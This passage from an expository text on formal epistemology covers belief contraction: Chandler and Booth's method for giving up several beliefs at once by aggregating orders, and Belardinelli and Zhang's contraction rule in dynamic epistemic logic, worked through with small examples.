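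The example is a strong argument against treating the encyclopaedia as a single sentence, and the shift has the same problem if we do. Suppose an encyclopaedia has three entries and a reader starts with all eight worlds at rank 0. If the reader learns the conjunction of the entries with firmness 1, the world where all three are true has rank 0 and the other seven have rank 1. When they then hear that the first entry is false, they have no opinion about the other two. If the reader instead learns each entry separately with firmness 1, the rank of a world is the number of entries that are false there. When they then hear that the first is false, they still believe the other two. This doesn't violate the postulate, because the correction contradicts only one of the things they learned.

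A fixed distribution doesn't help the reader either. After the correction, they believe whatever is true in the most probable worlds where the battle was in 1066, and these worlds are the same whether or not they opened the encyclopaedia. So although Casini and Straccia's rule violates the postulate Stalnaker criticised, it doesn't give the result he wanted.

### Giving up several beliefs at once

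A person may have to give up several beliefs together, for example on learning that one informant was the source of them all. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation*, explain why the obvious methods fail. The result of giving the beliefs up one at a time can depend on the order, and there is no principled way to choose one. Giving up the disjunction "α or β" removes both α and β but is too drastic, since a person can doubt each and still be sure that at least one is true.

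Chandler and Booth favour keeping the beliefs that would survive each of the single contractions. The person then admits every world that they would admit if they gave up any one of the beliefs alone. At the shop, giving up o alone admits both "closed" worlds and giving up b alone admits "open, no bread", so giving up both together leaves the person with no beliefs about the shop. This gives up more than either sequence does, but it treats both beliefs alike, since each sequence kept a conditional only because of the order of the contractions.

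Chandler and Booth's own example works in the same way. Someone believes that Alfred and Barry are both guilty, and would have no view about the case if they gave up that conjunction. If they give up only the belief that Barry is guilty, they also lose the belief that Alfred is, but they keep "if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred". If they give up both beliefs together, they lose the conditional as well.

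The case counts against a postulate tentatively proposed by André Fuhrmann and Hansson, which says that if giving up one set of beliefs already removes everything in a second set, then giving up both sets together should remove nothing more. Fuhrmann and Hansson reject the method of keeping what survives each individual contraction, because under that method a person who gives up more beliefs can never keep something they would have lost by giving up fewer. Chandler and Booth agree with Spohn that this is a weak objection without an independent reason to want such cases to be possible.

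For the next change, the person also needs a new order of worlds. Chandler and Booth build it from the orders that the single contractions would produce. They combine the first layers of these orders into the first layer of the new one, delete those worlds from every order, then repeat with what remains to form the next layer, and so on.

For the person with the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 10, giving up o alone would put "open, bread" and "closed, bread" first, then "open, no bread", then "closed, no bread". Giving up b alone would put the two "open" worlds first, then "closed, bread", then "closed, no bread". Combining the two first layers gives every world except "closed, no bread", which forms the second layer, so the person keeps "open or bread".

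The conditional beliefs that all the separate orders share may not fit any single order, so the simpler approach of keeping exactly those beliefs doesn't work. Chandler and Booth prove that their method yields the flattest order that includes them all, the one that commits the person to the least beyond them. They count the method's use of orders alone as an advantage, because they think the foundations of ranking theory still need careful assessment. Someone who wants to keep numerical ranks would have to adapt the method.

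### Hearing that something might be false

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how events such as public announcements change what several people believe about the world and about one another. In the standard version, an announcement eliminates the worlds where it is false. Elimination can't represent contraction, which has to bring worlds back. A common remedy is to order the worlds by plausibility and let events reorder them.

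Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) show in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that this remedy fails in a simple case. Alice believes that she locked her office. Bob tells her that the door might be open, and she suspends judgement. In the usual plausibility models, Alice also orders the possible events, and she compares world-event pairs by event first and by world only to break ties.

This procedure can't make "locked" and "open" equally plausible if "locked" was ahead before. To be level with a "locked" combination, an "open" one must involve a strictly more plausible event, because otherwise the old order of the worlds would put "locked" ahead. But in the final state, each "open" combination must also have a "locked" one at least as plausible, and that one must have another "open" one at least as plausible as itself, with a still more plausible event. The chain never ends, although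 the models require that there always be a most plausible combination. ∎

Numerical ranks avoid the problem because subtracting exactly κ(¬α) gives the two worlds the same rank. Belardinelli and Zhang instead drop the plausibility order. Under their rule, when people hear that φ might be false, those who believe φ add every world where it is false to the worlds they consider possible, and everyone else considers the same worlds possible as before.

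For a plain fact such as whether the door is locked, this is full meet contraction. Alice keeps her other beliefs about the office only in the form "if the door is locked, then …", because she has no ranking of which "open" worlds are least surprising. Without a ranking, however, the logic can describe people who are wrong about their own beliefs, such as an employer who sincerely claims to believe in equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. Models with a plausibility order rule such people out, because in these models anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it.

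The logic also covers announcements about beliefs, which can remove the beliefs they describe. Suppose Bob tells Alice that she might falsely believe that her door is closed. If she did falsely believe it, she now suspends judgement, so she no longer has the false belief. Many of the AGM postulates fail in Belardinelli and Zhang's logic because a contraction can change the truth value of sentences about what people believe.
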